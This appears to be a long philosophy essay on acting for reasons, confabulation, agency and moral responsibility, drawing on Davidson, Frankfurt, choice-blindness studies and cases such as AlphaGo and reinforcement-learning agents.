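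Some philosophers have tried to meet Davidson's challenge without appealing to causes. Suppose Mary eats asparagus, which is both healthy and delicious. They would say she eats it for her health if she would still have eaten it had it tasted bad, but would not have eaten it had it been unhealthy. Larry is a problem for this test if he would have gone for the soda even on a day when he did not need a haircut. In any case, Mary could easily be wrong about what she would have done, so giving up Davidson's causes would not make people infallible about their reasons.

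A belief can also cause an act without supplying the reason for it. *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* (Butterfill, 2001) describes Richard, who wants a subordinate to think well of him and does her favours because he believes that she is rich. Richard also thinks that favours do not impress rich people, but he cannot help himself. His belief about her wealth causes the favours even though, given what he thinks, it is a reason not to do them. Davidson's account therefore needs the belief and desire to cause the act in the right way, and philosophers have not agreed on what that way is.

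### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Like everyone he knows, Huck believes this is stealing from Jim's owner. He decides to turn Jim in, but when he meets two slave hunters he cannot do it, and he lies to protect Jim. Huck explains this as weakness and concludes that he might as well give up trying to be good.

Jonathan Bennett, in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, treated Huck's refusal to betray Jim as a case in which sympathy defeats a bad morality. Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, thinks that more may be involved. She agrees that if Huck were merely squeamish, much as people are soft on animals with big eyes, he would not be acting for a reason. But on the raft Huck constantly notices, without ever reflecting on it, that Jim is a person like himself. He even surprises himself by apologising to Jim. On her reading, this perception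 is a large part of why Huck is unwilling to betray Jim, and Jim's being a person is also why betraying him would be wrong. Huck therefore acts for a good reason, although he does not know that it is a good reason or that he is acting on it.

Arpaly contrasts Huck with Ron, an extremist who would like to kill a woman named Tamara. Ron wants to do the right thing, and he refrains because Tamara is Jewish and he believes that only killing Jews is wrong. But her ethnicity is not what makes killing her wrong. Arpaly thinks that Huck deserves praise and Ron does not, even though Ron could accurately explain his motive and Huck could not.

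In *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, Holton doubts that Huck is so ignorant of himself. He calls what Arpaly describes "moral blindsight", after patients who respond to objects they say they cannot see, and he thinks philosophers have failed to find realistic cases of it. In notes for a public reading, Twain described the episode as a collision between "a sound heart & a deformed conscience". Holton takes this to mean that Huck can recognise the pull of his heart as moral. Twain also remembered that when he was ten he saw a man kill a slave with a lump of iron ore, which seemed to him "somehow wrong, though why wrong I was not deep enough to explain".

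Arpaly answers that her argument does not depend on what Twain meant. Holton replies that an imaginable case is not enough, because the question is how people's motives actually work. This is a fair demand, and one of Arpaly's everyday examples meets only part of it. A student preaches selfishness but loses sleep helping his classmates. He presumably knows that he is helping them because they need it, and fails to see only that their need is a good reason. Cases like his are common, but they show only that people act for reasons they would not defend, not that people act for reasons they cannot detect. Either way, when Huck attributes his action to weakness, he leaves out what moved him.

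### Whether a reason needs deliberation

Arpaly and the philosopher Timothy Schroeder argued in 2012 that acting for a reason cannot depend on deliberation. If they are right, Huck may have acted for a reason even though he never weighed Jim's humanity when deciding what to do. Their argument is a regress like Ryle's. People deliberate for reasons too, as when a woman choosing a flat compares rents because money is short. If acting for a reason required deliberation, she would first have to deliberate about whether to compare them, and so on. People must therefore be able to respond to reasons through some process other than deliberation. Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that deliberation is a valuable tool, which people use by means of that more basic capacity. Their argument still leaves room for the view that people must recognise their reasons when they act, because someone can recognise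 a reason without deliberating about it.

Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher in the tradition of Kant, argues that to act rationally, an agent must see for himself how his belief and desire are connected, and this recognition must move him to act. Otherwise the belief and desire merely operate in him. *Acting for a Reason and Following a Principle* (McAninch, 2014) sets out her argument. Suppose someone has conditioned a man to put a coin into a pencil sharpener whenever he wants a drink. His desire for a drink and his belief that the object is a pencil sharpener cause his behaviour, but he is not acting rationally. If the conditioning instead made him put the coin into a drinks machine, his behaviour would make sense, but he would be no more rational.

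The philosopher Peter Railton objected that recognition can also merely happen to someone. Suppose a woman wants more satisfying work, believes a new job would provide it, and recognises this as a reason to look for one. Her recognition might also be the product of conditioning. To rule that out, she would have to recognise a reason for her recognition, then a reason for that, and so on.

Korsgaard answers that some principles are part of what acting is. Someone who flails in a pool is swimming badly, and not merely splashing, because he is trying to propel himself through the water. Similarly, anyone who acts is trying to follow the principle of taking the means to some end. Korsgaard thinks that when this principle guides the woman's recognition that she has a reason, she needs no further recognition. McAninch replies that if following the principle requires the woman to recognise that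 it gives her a reason, the regress continues. If she can follow it without such recognition and still be active, it is unclear why she could not act on her original belief and desire in the same way.

This is a strong objection to requiring recognition for every act done for a reason, but a weaker one to the idea that recognition matters when it occurs. Butterfill describes a driver, Tom, who overtakes recklessly to impress his passenger although he knows that bad driving will not impress her. If he wrongly believed that it would, he would only be misguided. As it is, he is irrational because he fails by a standard he himself accepts, and an agent with no view of its reasons could not fail in this way.

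### Acting so as to make sense to oneself

The philosopher David Velleman gives another argument for self-knowledge. Someone walking up Fifth Avenue who suddenly realised they had no idea what they were doing there would probably stop until they remembered. Velleman infers that people want to understand what they are doing, and that this desire always influences how they act. They tend to do what they expect to do and what makes sense to them given their motives. On his view, intentional action aims at self-understanding, and a reason for an action is a consideration that would make it intelligible to the agent.

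Velleman can therefore separate motives from reasons. In *Discussion on the Possibility of Practical Reason*, he writes that an agent can act on motives "without acting for any reason at all", because having a motive does not involve treating anything as a justification. In *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992), he imagines meeting an old friend to settle a small disagreement. His replies grow sharper and the two part in anger. Later he realises that weeks of resentment had produced a decision to end the friendship, which made him speak as he did. His desires and beliefs caused his words and made sense of them, but he feels that the resentment was speaking, not he.

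The example describes a common experience, but Velleman's feeling may not settle whose words they were. The friend may think he has just heard the truth for the first time. Critics also doubt that people have such a deep desire for self-knowledge. They point out that someone who finds himself acting unexpectedly could satisfy the desire by changing his belief about what he is doing, without changing his behaviour.

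Velleman's example involves a difference between acting on a reason and acting on it as one's own. *Two ways of relating to (and acting for) reasons* argues that people do both. In what it calls the endorsement relationship, an agent takes a reason to be her own and approves of it. In the directed relationship, a reason produces her action without her endorsing it. For example, a shop assistant who thinks the refund policy is silly may still refuse a refund because the policy forbids one. She knows her reason, so failing to endorse a reason is different from not knowing it. The resentful friend neither knew the reason nor endorsed it, so it is hard to tell whether Velleman's example depends on the lack of knowledge or the lack of endorsement.

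### Agents that cannot report

None of these views requires an agent to speak, since someone who has lost her speech can still want a haircut, see Jim as a person, recognise a reason or understand what she is doing. The views differ on agents that have never had a language.

Davidson's causal account, taken alone, requires only the right beliefs and desires. But Davidson thought that a creature cannot have beliefs unless it has the concept of belief, and he denied that animals have it, so on his view they do not act for reasons. Arpaly requires only that the agent respond to the considerations that count, whether or not it has any opinion about them. Korsgaard holds that animals act, guided by something like perception, but do not step back and treat a consideration as a reason. On Velleman's view, an agent with no conception of itself could have motives and pursue goals, but would lack the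 self-understanding that turns such activity into action in the full sense.

Butterfill thinks there are two kinds of purposive action. Some acts happen because they are reasonable, although the agent does not consider what makes them so. For example, people running for the last bus usually do not think about why running should help, which might be because the driver will see them and wait or because they will reach the stop in time. Other acts happen partly because the agent sees the reasons for them.

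Butterfill's evidence for the unreflective kind includes an experiment by the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. A rat learned to press a lever for sugar solution. The experimenters then made the rat ill, which gave it an aversion to the solution, and kept it away from sugar until it recovered. When the rat could reach the lever again, it pressed as vigorously as a rat that still liked sugar, and stopped only after it encountered the solution again. If the rat had merely associated the lever with something it now disliked, it should have pressed less from the start. Butterfill infers that it was pressing to get sugar and had not yet discovered its own aversion. The result, as simplified here, might also fit a habit that breaks after one unpleasant encounter. Butterfill notes that the actual experiments used further controls, and he admits that someone may yet explain the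 behaviour by association.

### Explanations that people invent

Psychologists have tested whether people know why they act. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) collected much of the early evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one study, 52 passers-by in a shop said which of four pairs of stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and when they suggested it, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

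In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions that seemed unrelated. Learning pairs such as "ocean" and "moon" doubled, from 10 to 20 per cent, the rate at which they gave target answers such as "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. They tended to say they chose Tide because it was the best-known brand or because their mother used it. Nisbett and Wilson also found that people's explanations of their own judgements closely matched the guesses of outsiders who had only read a description of the situation. They concluded that people often explain their behaviour with common-sense theories of what usually causes it, rather than by observing the causes in themselves.

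An invented explanation of one's own behaviour that one sincerely believes is a *confabulation*. (False explanations by language models raise a similar problem, and Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, draw the parallel with human introspection.)

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978) objected that Nisbett and Wilson had asked participants for something they could not have known. Nisbett and Wilson discovered the influence of the word pairs by comparing groups, but each student was in only one group. The match between participants' answers and outsiders' guesses also doesn't show whether participants knew their own motives, because people who know their motives may give the same answers as outsiders who guess well.

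Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) raised a further problem with the stockings study, arguing that position may have affected choices only indirectly. If shoppers looked along the row from left to right and compared each pair with the one before, each new pair may have seemed slightly better. Their belief about its quality would then be the immediate cause of their choice, as they said it was. The preference for the right is also not a general rule. Paul Rodway and colleagues (2012) found that people choosing from a row of five similar items tended to prefer the middle one.

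Even if position did influence the choice directly, it was probably not anyone's motivating reason, because no shopper thought that being on the right counted in favour of a pair of stockings. Like the man who snapped at his children after a bad night, the shoppers did not know one of the causes of their behaviour. They could still know what they were trying to do, which was to pick the best pair.

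### Choice blindness

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials they handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On three trials they used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead, and asked the same question.

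People noticed at most 26 per cent of these swaps, including any they said afterwards that they had suspected. When they missed a swap, they usually explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. Raters found no difference in emotion, specificity or certainty between these explanations and the ones people gave for their actual choices. Of the people who noticed nothing, 84 per cent later said they would have noticed such a swap. The researchers called the effect *choice blindness*.

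The effect extends beyond photographs and laboratories. Hall and colleagues (2010) had 180 supermarket customers taste two jams or smell two teas, choose one, and then sample it again and explain their choice. The researchers had secretly switched the contents. Customers noticed no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) reversed some of the answers that 160 people had given to a survey about moral questions. When people read their answers back, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued for the opposite of what they had first said.

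These results have held up well, but they show less about reasons than they first seem to. Someone who takes the wrong photograph to be her choice is mistaken about what she chose, and therefore about why she chose it. She may still be telling the truth about what she likes in the face in front of her. Some people may have been too polite to accuse the experimenter of an error, though politeness does not easily explain why they later insisted that they would have noticed a switch.

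Better questions help too, as they did with the fielders. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the photograph experiment, but for some choices an interviewer first helped people recall in detail how they had chosen. With this help, they detected 80 per cent of the swaps. They evidently had information about their choices that they do not normally use.

An invented explanation can also affect what people do next. When Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2014) asked people to choose again between the same faces, a swap made people more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected. Velleman could welcome this result, because it suggests that people adjust their behaviour to fit their account of themselves. But here the account was false when they first gave it and became truer only afterwards.

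### When people's reports are reliable

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that the accuracy of a report depends on how the researcher asks for it. People can report what they are attending to. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 in her head can say "carry the two" as she does it, and can still report that step accurately just after a short task. Her report becomes less reliable if she has to wait, if the question is about things she never attended to, or if the researcher asks her to explain her thoughts rather than just voice them. In the last two cases she has to infer an answer, which she may mistake for a memory.

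On this account, many of Nisbett and Wilson's participants gave poor answers because the researchers asked them afterwards about causes they had never attended to. It also explains why a skilled person may have little to say about what she does, since practice lets her do many things without the attention they once required.

Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke while doing a task with people who did it silently. Thinking aloud made almost no difference to how well people did (a correlation of −.03, where 0 means no relationship), but people who had to describe or explain what they were doing did better than those who worked in silence. The first result does not prove that what people say aloud is complete, because a person could leave out half of her thoughts without doing the task any worse.

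Most questions about reasons fall outside these conditions, because people are usually asked "Why did you do that?" after they have acted. They can still answer well if they had the reason in mind at the time. Someone who thought "It's raining" as she picked up her umbrella can report that thought. But Davidson's point still applies, because a person who is thinking about Charles's pain as he acts can truthfully report the thought and still be wrong that it moved him.

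### From an invented explanation to a disowned act

It is tempting to argue as follows:

1. The agent invented her explanation of what she did.
2. So what she did was not her own act.

The conclusion needs a further premise. The most direct one would be that an act is an agent's own only if her later explanation of it comes from whatever produced the act. Choice blindness makes this hard to believe. After a woman points to the face she prefers, the experimenter decides whether to hand her that photograph or the other one. If he hands her the other one, she invents an explanation for choosing it. But she has already pointed, and her pointing was the same either way, so the swap cannot make it someone else's act.

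A more plausible premise is that an agent must know her reason *when she acts*. Velleman and Korsgaard could defend something like this, although Arpaly would reject it. The argument is then valid only if the invented explanation also shows that the agent did not know her reason at the time, and often it does not. She may have known her reason and forgotten it, or she may have been describing the wrong photograph.

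A person who invents a reason for an act may still have had a real one. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied a patient whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of his brain. They showed a snow scene to the right half, which controls the left hand, and a chicken's claw to the left half, which in this patient controlled speech. His left hand picked out a picture of a shovel. Asked why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. He had invented this explanation, but something in him had picked the shovel for a sensible reason, because shovels go with snow. It is harder to say whether that reason was *his*, since the half of his brain that controlled speech did not have it. Shoppers and students have no such division, so the patient is a poor guide to whether their acts are their own.

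José Delgado reported in 1969 that when he stimulated a patient's brain with an electrode, the patient turned his head and body as if looking for something. When Delgado asked what he was doing, the patient gave answers such as "I am looking for my slippers." Many people would deny that this was the patient's own act, because the electrode had made him turn. They would deny it just as firmly if he had said that he had no idea why he was turning his head, so the invented explanation is not their reason.

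## What makes behaviour the agent's own

Delgado's patient turned his head because of an electrode, not because of anything he wanted. If reasons are causes, as Davidson held, this suggests that behaviour is an agent's own when the agent's beliefs and desires cause it, though Davidson himself produced the best-known counterexample to this rule.

### The right causes by the wrong route

In the counterexample, a climber's wish to drop his companion unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire, and his belief that loosening his grip would satisfy it, give him a reason to let go and cause his hand to open, yet he does not act. Philosophers call this *causal deviance* because the right states of mind cause the right movement in the wrong way.

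In *Freedom to Act* (1973), Davidson compares the climber with a gunman who misses his victim by a mile but stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The gunman fires intentionally, and only what follows the shot departs from his plan. One can try to exclude this case by requiring events to follow roughly the course the agent had in mind. The climber's case is harder to exclude, because his belief and desire unnerve him before he has done anything. Adding that they make him want to loosen his hold would not help, since that want might unnerve him too. Davidson despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action if they are to be the reasons for it.

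The climber may be able to explain correctly that his hand opened because the thought of dropping his companion frightened him so much. Opening his hand would still not be something he did. An agent can therefore correctly explain behaviour that is not its own action.

Some philosophers look instead at how the movement would have changed in different circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this idea to the climber. If he were letting go on purpose and the rope were sticky, he would work his fingers free. If he noticed a safety latch fastening the rope to his hips, he would change what he was doing, because opening his hand would no longer drop the other man. The unnerved climber's hand would open in the same way whatever he learned about the rope.

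This excludes the climber, but it may count too much behaviour as the agent's own. Suppose a man's nerves are damaged, and a surgeon reads his intentions from a monitor and moves his arm by remote control to match. The arm now responds to his intentions as it should, but only because the surgeon chooses to cooperate. It is unclear whether the man or the surgeon is moving the arm.

### Guidance

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected that causal theories distinguish actions from mere happenings by what came before them. On such a theory, a person's movement could still count as his action even if he lost all connection with his body the moment it began. The lecture notes *Frankfurt's Further Objections to Causal Theories of Action* quote him as describing action as "behaviour whose course is under the guidance of an agent".

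Frankfurt holds that behaviour is purposive when its course adjusts to make up for forces that would otherwise interfere with it. The widening of a person's pupils when the light fades is purposive in this sense, but a mechanism in the person makes the adjustment, rather than the person. Behaviour is an action only if the agent guides it.

An agent can guide something without doing anything to it. Frankfurt imagines a driver whose car is coasting downhill. If the driver is happy with its speed and direction, he may never touch the brake or turn the wheel. The car is still under his guidance as long as he is ready and able to intervene.

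Frankfurt compares a spider walking along the ground with a spider whose legs move in the same pattern because a boy is pulling strings tied to them. Only the first spider is doing something. Frankfurt concludes that the contrast between acting and being moved does not depend on abilities that only people have.

Someone who thinks that every action requires an intention could reply that spiders have intentions too, a possibility that *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* raises. Some jumping spiders take long detours to reach their prey, so the idea is not absurd. But spiders cannot report intentions, so whether or not they have them, they act without being able to say anything about what they do.

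Frankfurt's account must distinguish guidance by an agent from guidance by one of its parts. One suggestion is that an agent fits what it is doing to its other activities. A walking spider will stop for prey or run from a wasp, whereas a pupil responds to light whatever the person is trying to do. AlphaZero's moves meet this standard within a game, because it changes course when its opponent does something unexpected and chooses each move for its effect on the result. A thermostat may meet it too, since it has no other activity for its heating to conflict with. One can reply that a thermostat controls too little to be an agent, but then it differs from AlphaZero only in degree.

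Explaining action by guidance may not be an alternative to explaining it by causes. Setiya, for example, holds that when someone acts intentionally, a desire causes the behaviour and then continues to guide it. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, argues that philosophers should stop trying to rescue causal theories and start from the intuition that control identifies agency. They disagree about whether control must come from a desire, but an agent can have a desire, or control its behaviour, without being able to put either into words.

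Some behaviour lies between acting and being moved. In an essay in *The Importance of What We Care About* (1988), Frankfurt says that a person idly drumming his fingers is active, because he is the one moving them, but is not performing an action. The woman who twists a puzzle ring while on the phone seems to be in the same position. She cannot say why she is doing it, but the twisting is still hers in a way that a twitch would not be.

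### AlphaGo's victory

If guidance is enough for attribution, a game-playing program can get credit for its play. Kieval argues for this in *Artificial achievements* (2023), using the match between AlphaGo, AlphaZero's forerunner, and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. AlphaGo won 4–1 (Scientific American, *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*). In the second game it made a move that baffled the commentators. According to the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, the program had calculated that a human would play that move about one time in 10,000.

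Kieval takes his account of achievement from the philosopher Gwen Bradford, who holds that an achievement must be difficult and result from the achiever's competence. A lottery win meets neither condition. Kieval argues that AlphaGo's victory has the essential features of an achievement and is directly attributable to the program, although even its designers cannot follow the process that produced the victory.

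The argument about competence is strong. AlphaGo won because it was good at Go, and its designers could not have found those moves themselves. They deserve credit for building it, as a coach does for training a champion, but AlphaGo won the match. The argument about difficulty is weaker, because Bradford explains difficulty in terms of effort, and it is not clear that a program makes any. If running through many positions counts as effort, then a pocket calculator makes some too. Kieval also points out that if machines have achievements, some achievements may be worthless on Bradford's theory, which traces the value of achievements to the exercise of distinctively human capacities.

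None of this requires AlphaGo to explain its moves. It also doesn't show that AlphaGo deserves praise the way a generous person does, since generosity requires caring about something besides winning.

### The missing agent

Velleman thinks the usual causal account of action leaves something out, even when the causes operate in the right way. In that account, a desire and a belief produce an intention, and the intention moves the body. Velleman complains in *What Happens When Someone Acts?* that the person does nothing in this account and is only the place where these events occur. He holds that an agent's part is to consider competing motives and add force to the one supported by better reasons. In his theory, the desire to act in accordance with reasons plays this part.

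A critic may answer that nobody makes this complaint about digestion. An account of what the stomach and its enzymes do doesn't leave out the person, because a person's digesting consists in those processes. But nobody feels that their digestion happened in spite of them, and people do feel this about some of what they do, as Velleman did about his angry words to his friend. His complaint makes most sense as a question about what is missing on those occasions.

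Frankfurt gives an answer in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He describes two drug addicts who both want the drug and take it. One is content to have this desire. The other hates it and wants to be moved by his desire to stay clean instead. Frankfurt calls this wish for a particular desire to move one to act a *second-order volition*. The unwilling addict guides his hand to the drug as skilfully as the other, but he does not identify with the desire that moves him, and Frankfurt thinks he can truthfully say that it moves him against his will.

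Gary Watson objected that a second-order desire is only another desire. If the addict can be alienated from his craving, he could also be alienated from his wish to be free of it, and a third-order desire would have the same problem. Frankfurt replied that a person can end the series by committing himself decisively to a desire, but it is hard to say what makes a commitment decisive. Huckleberry Finn is also a difficult case for Frankfurt. He does not identify with his unwillingness to betray Jim and regards it as a weakness, yet many readers think that protecting Jim expresses who he is better than anything else he does.

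Identification requires an agent to have attitudes towards its own desires, but not to express them, so an addict who cannot speak could still be unwilling. Frankfurt called a creature without such attitudes a *wanton*, and he included animals and very young children. Wantons still act, because Frankfurt made identification a condition for being a person with free will, not for acting. AlphaZero would be at most a wanton, because it has no attitude towards its aim of winning.

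### Responsiveness and ownership

Frankfurt also changed how philosophers think about responsibility. Suppose Jones decides to shoot someone and does so. Jones doesn't know that a neuroscientist named Black was ready to make him do it if he wavered. Jones could not have avoided the shooting, but Black never intervened, so Jones seems fully responsible. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza inferred in *Responsibility and Control* (1998) that responsibility depends on the process that actually produces the act, which they call its mechanism. They set two conditions on this mechanism.

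The mechanism must be *responsive to reasons*. If it operated in other circumstances, the agent would have to recognise reasons to act differently, including some moral ones, in a pattern that makes sense. Someone who would skip a concert if the ticket cost £1,000, but not if it cost £2,000, shows no such pattern. In at least some of these circumstances, the mechanism would also have to lead the agent to act on the reason. Fischer and Ravizza require much less for acting on reasons than for recognising them, because people often recognise a good reason and ignore it, and are still responsible when they do.

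The mechanism must also be *the agent's own*. Agents make it their own by taking responsibility for it, usually as they grow up. A child learns that her choices affect the world, and comes to accept that other people may fairly resent or thank her for them. She must have this view of herself, even if she never spells it out, and it must rest on evidence in an appropriate way.

Neither condition requires the agent to state why it acted on a particular occasion. The shopper who can't say what drew her to a pair of stockings might have chosen differently if she had spotted a hole in them, and she regards the choice as hers. AlphaZero's search responds to a narrow range of reasons, since a threat to its king changes its move. But AlphaZero doesn't respond to moral reasons or see itself as a fair target of resentment.

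### Upbringing, manipulation and training

Being shaped by other people does not by itself prevent a trained system from owning its mechanism. Parents and teachers shape children, and nobody chooses the character they start with, so if outside shaping were enough to rule out ownership, no human act would be anyone's own.

Some ways of shaping an agent's values do seem to stop the resulting behaviour from being its own. The philosopher Alfred Mele imagines Ann, who works at philosophy night and day because she loves it, and her easygoing colleague Beth. Their dean wants more work from Beth, so he hires brainwashers to replace her values overnight with copies of Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and endorses her devotion just as warmly. Many people judge that Ann's devotion is her own and Beth's is not, although the two women now value philosophy in the same way.

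Frankfurt accepted the opposite verdict, because he thought that how a person came to identify with a desire is irrelevant. Fischer and Ravizza say that Beth has not taken responsibility for the mechanism the brainwashers gave her. But the brainwashers could also have implanted the attitude of taking responsibility, and then Fischer and Ravizza must rely on their requirement that this attitude rest on evidence. Derk Pereboom develops the problem through a series of cases that change gradually, from scientists who control a man's reasoning directly, to scientists who program him at the start of his life, to a strict upbringing, and finally to an ordinary life in a deterministic world. He finds no step at which responsibility could begin, so he concludes that the man is not responsible in any of the cases.

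It is hard to draw a line between the cases in Pereboom's series, but Beth's case differs from most upbringings because she already had values she could have used to consider new ones, and the brainwashers gave her no chance to do so. A good upbringing gives a child some ability to question what she has learned, and she questions it more as she grows up.

AlphaZero began with random parameters, so its training did not override any earlier aims. In this respect, its training is closer to an infant's first years than to Beth's case. Retraining a language model that already has settled ways of answering questions looks more like Beth's case, if the model has values at all. So training does not in itself prevent ownership, but AlphaZero lacks any process by which it could come to take responsibility for what it does.

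### An aim that learning cannot change

In the 2026 talk *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada gives a more specific reason for doubt. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns which actions earn the most reward over time. A *reward function* fixes how much reward each outcome brings, and the designer, or biology, must supply it before learning can start. Suppose the reward function favours cheese over grapes. The agent may end up with grapes by mistake, or because it has not yet learned where the cheese is. But if it knows what its actions lead to and makes no mistakes, it can only choose cheese.

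If the reward function favoured something bad instead of cheese, the agent could not knowingly and competently do good, and it could not learn to, because the reward function is the standard by which it learns. Sripada concludes that such an agent is not truly responsible for its bad actions or, more generally, for anything it does. He thinks it plausible that humans learn this way too, which would mean they are not responsible either, but he treats whether they do as an open empirical question.

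Sripada considers several ways an agent might avoid having a fixed aim. A larger world would give the agent more options but leave its aim unchanged, and randomness would only make the agent less predictable. A higher-order reward function could select the ordinary one, but the higher-order function would itself be fixed. Sripada also considers an agent whose aim is to do whatever morality requires. It might begin by deceiving people for gain, reflect on whether everyone could act that way, and stop. He replies that another agent might begin with the aim of serving its own interests, and the same reflection would not lead it to stop.

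This last answer does not support Sripada's general conclusion. It shows that the selfish agent cannot respond to moral reasons, but Fischer and Ravizza would already excuse that agent, because their first condition requires some response to such reasons. It does not show that the agent with the moral aim is in the same position. To excuse both agents, Sripada would have to say that nobody is responsible for acting on an aim they did not choose. That is close to an argument by the philosopher Galen Strawson, and Sripada does not want his argument to depend on it.

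It is also doubtful that a reward function remains a system's aim after training ends. The four numbers that make a simple policy stop at a red light could be the same whether a reward, a penalty or a demonstration produced them. But the policy did not choose those numbers either, so Sripada's worry still applies, to the numbers rather than to the reward function.

Sripada does not mention explanation in his argument. On his view, a reinforcement learner that described its reward function perfectly would be no more responsible than one that could not describe it at all.

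### Three kinds of responsibility

Sripada calls agents responsible if it is appropriate to praise, blame or punish them. David Shoemaker (2011) argued that this is only one of three kinds of responsibility. He calls an act *attributable* to someone if it expresses what she cares about or is committed to; it is not enough that the act wasn't an accident. She is *answerable* for it if others can properly ask why she did it and expect her to give the reasons she thought favoured it over the alternatives. She is *accountable* if others can properly resent or penalise her for failing to meet a demand they were entitled to make.

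Shoemaker thinks a person can be responsible in one sense but not in another. Suppose a mother still loves a son who has treated her terribly, although she thinks she has no good reason to. We can learn a great deal about her from this love, but it may be pointless to ask her to justify it. A psychopath may be able to give his reasons for cheating someone but be unable to see why the victim's interests should matter to him. He could then be answerable without being fully accountable.

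Angela Smith (2012) replied that answerability is the only kind of responsibility. Being responsible for something means being open, in principle, to a demand to justify it. On her view, someone who forgets a close friend's birthday can be responsible for forgetting, even though she didn't choose to and had no reason for it. Her friend may fairly ask what the lapse shows about how much he matters to her. Smith could also say that the mother's love reflects a judgement about her son's importance, and that it makes sense to ask her to justify that judgement even if she has no good answer.

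The case for requiring an agent to be able to state its reasons is strongest when we ask whether it is responsible for an act, because answering for an act partly means saying something about why one did it. By contrast, we can tell that a spider is walking without knowing its reasons. If Shoemaker is right, a system that could not give its reasons might still produce behaviour attributable to it. If Smith is right, a system that could not properly be asked for its reasons would not be responsible in any sense, though it might still act.

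### Answering without an account

An agent can rightly be asked to explain an action even when it cannot do so. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, describe a doctor who misses a diagnosis, leaving the patient permanently disabled. She looked at the symptoms and test results and judged that they pointed to another disease, but even in hindsight she cannot work out why she made the mistake. She might invent an explanation, but she does not have one. She is still the person who must answer to the patient, even if she turns out not to be to blame.

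Vallor and Vierkant draw on the philosopher Antony Duff, who points out that people can answer for what they did in many ways besides justifying it. A patient may care less about a doctor's reasoning than about an apology, help, or a change in how the doctor works. They also follow Maximilian Kiener, who argues that people can be answerable even when they have no account to give. A man who hits someone without thinking can recognise his victim's right to ask why, even though he has no idea what to say.

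So an agent can be answerable without having an account of each act, but it is less clear that it could be answerable if it never had one. The doctor understands the question and can usually explain her diagnoses, which is partly why her failure this time is worth discussing. If she had never been able to give a reason for anything, it would make less sense to ask her for one now. The most defensible requirement is a general ability to understand requests for reasons and respond to them, even if the agent sometimes has nothing true to say. Someone who loses her speech after a stroke can keep this ability, because she can still see that she owes another person an answer.

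An agent that always produces an explanation may still lack the ability to explain what it does. A language model will give a reason whenever someone asks, but a person who explains her own act also vouches for what she says and can be blamed if it is false. Sparrow et al. (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that if machines cannot be held responsible, this affects when their outputs can serve as reasons for belief.

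### Automatism

Criminal law has a defence, called *automatism*, for movements of a person's body that are not the person's own actions. It covers convulsions, reflexes and some things done while asleep. In 1987, a Canadian named Kenneth Parks got up in the night, drove about 23 kilometres to his parents-in-law's house and killed his mother-in-law. The jury accepted that he had been asleep throughout and acquitted him, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the verdict in 1992.

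Something guided Parks's car around corners. If guidance is enough for action, then either Parks acted, or the guidance belonged to a part of him rather than to Parks himself, as it does when his pupils adjust to light. The verdict fits better with the guidance belonging only to a part of him, because his concern for his family and his ability to see what he was doing did not influence where he went.

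English judges have kept the defence of automatism narrow. In *Attorney-General's Reference (No 2 of 1992)*, a lorry driver had drifted along the hard shoulder of a motorway and killed two people. An expert witness said that a long, monotonous drive can put a driver in a trance in which he steers without awareness. The Court of Appeal held that this could not be automatism, which requires a total loss of voluntary control, because the driver had kept some control of his lorry. It is hard to see why Parks had less control than the lorry driver. But neither decision depended on whether the man could explain himself afterwards. A driver who was awake and in control has no defence just because he honestly doesn't know why he swerved.

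Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, consider whether model-free agents are automatons in this sense. A *model-free* agent has learned by trial and error which action to take in each situation, and it does not predict what the action will lead to. Ashton and Franklin suggest that if such agents display automatism, perhaps the agents cannot act intentionally, but they then argue that the agents can have intentions even though they cannot explain their actions.

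Automatism is a poor comparison for a learned policy that cannot explain what it does. The defence excuses Parks because his waking self, with its own values and judgement, had no part in what happened. A trained policy has no waking state to lapse from, so even if we described it as always sleepwalking, there would be nobody for the defence to excuse.

Ashton and Franklin also mention provocation, which applies when someone reasonably loses self-control for a moment. It can reduce the person's guilt but does not remove it, perhaps because the anger is still their own.

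### Who answers when a machine is wrong

Philosophers often say that AI systems create a *responsibility gap*, because nobody fully understands or controls what they do. Vallor and Vierkant think this misidentifies the problem, since the same is true of humans. People often confabulate their reasons, and hunger, tiredness and unnoticed features of a situation affect their choices, yet they still hold one another responsible. Some of Vallor and Vierkant's evidence is weak, such as a study in which glimpses of a national flag too brief to notice moved voters towards central parties. They acknowledge that researchers dispute whether such effects can be reproduced. The case of the doctor supports their point without relying on these effects.

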